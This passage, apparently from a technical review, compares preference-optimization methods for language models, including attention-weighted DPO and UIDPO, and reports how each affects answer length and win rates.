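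*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, from May 2026, takes its weights from the model's attention, which measures how strongly the model draws on each token. It keeps each answer's total weight proportional to its length, so a 400-token answer still has twice the total weight of a 200-token one. As the first section reported, length normalisation, which removes this proportionality, lowered the method's scores. Researchers who weight tokens therefore do not all aim to give answers equal total weight.

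Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, stop adding up log-probabilities altogether. Their method, UIDPO, draws on a theory from psycholinguistics that people prefer language in which information arrives at an even rate. It rewards an answer whose token log-probabilities vary widely overall but change smoothly from one token to the next:

$$r_{\text{UIDPO}}(x,y) = \beta\big(\alpha\,U_{\text{global}} - (1-\alpha)\,U_{\text{local}}\big)$$

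$U_{\text{global}}$ is the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities, $U_{\text{local}}$ measures how abruptly they change over three neighbouring tokens, and $\alpha$ balances the two. Neither measure increases just because a response has more tokens.

On Llama 3 8B Instruct, UIDPO's answers averaged 1,825 characters, compared with 1,861 for SimPO retrained on the same data. This 2% difference in length is negligible. UIDPO's length-controlled win rate was 49.0% against SimPO's 51.9%, though UIDPO scored higher with a different judge. Li and Xu put the error at about 2.5 points, so it is hard to tell which method gives better answers. They did not compare UIDPO with SamPO or LD-DPO.

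In their ablations on Mistral 7B Instruct, a reward that used only the standard deviation shortened answers from the starting model's 1,500 characters to 812. Reversing its sign lengthened answers to 7,221 characters, because long stretches of nonsense lower the standard deviation. A reward with no sum over tokens can still change length greatly if length affects the quantity it measures.
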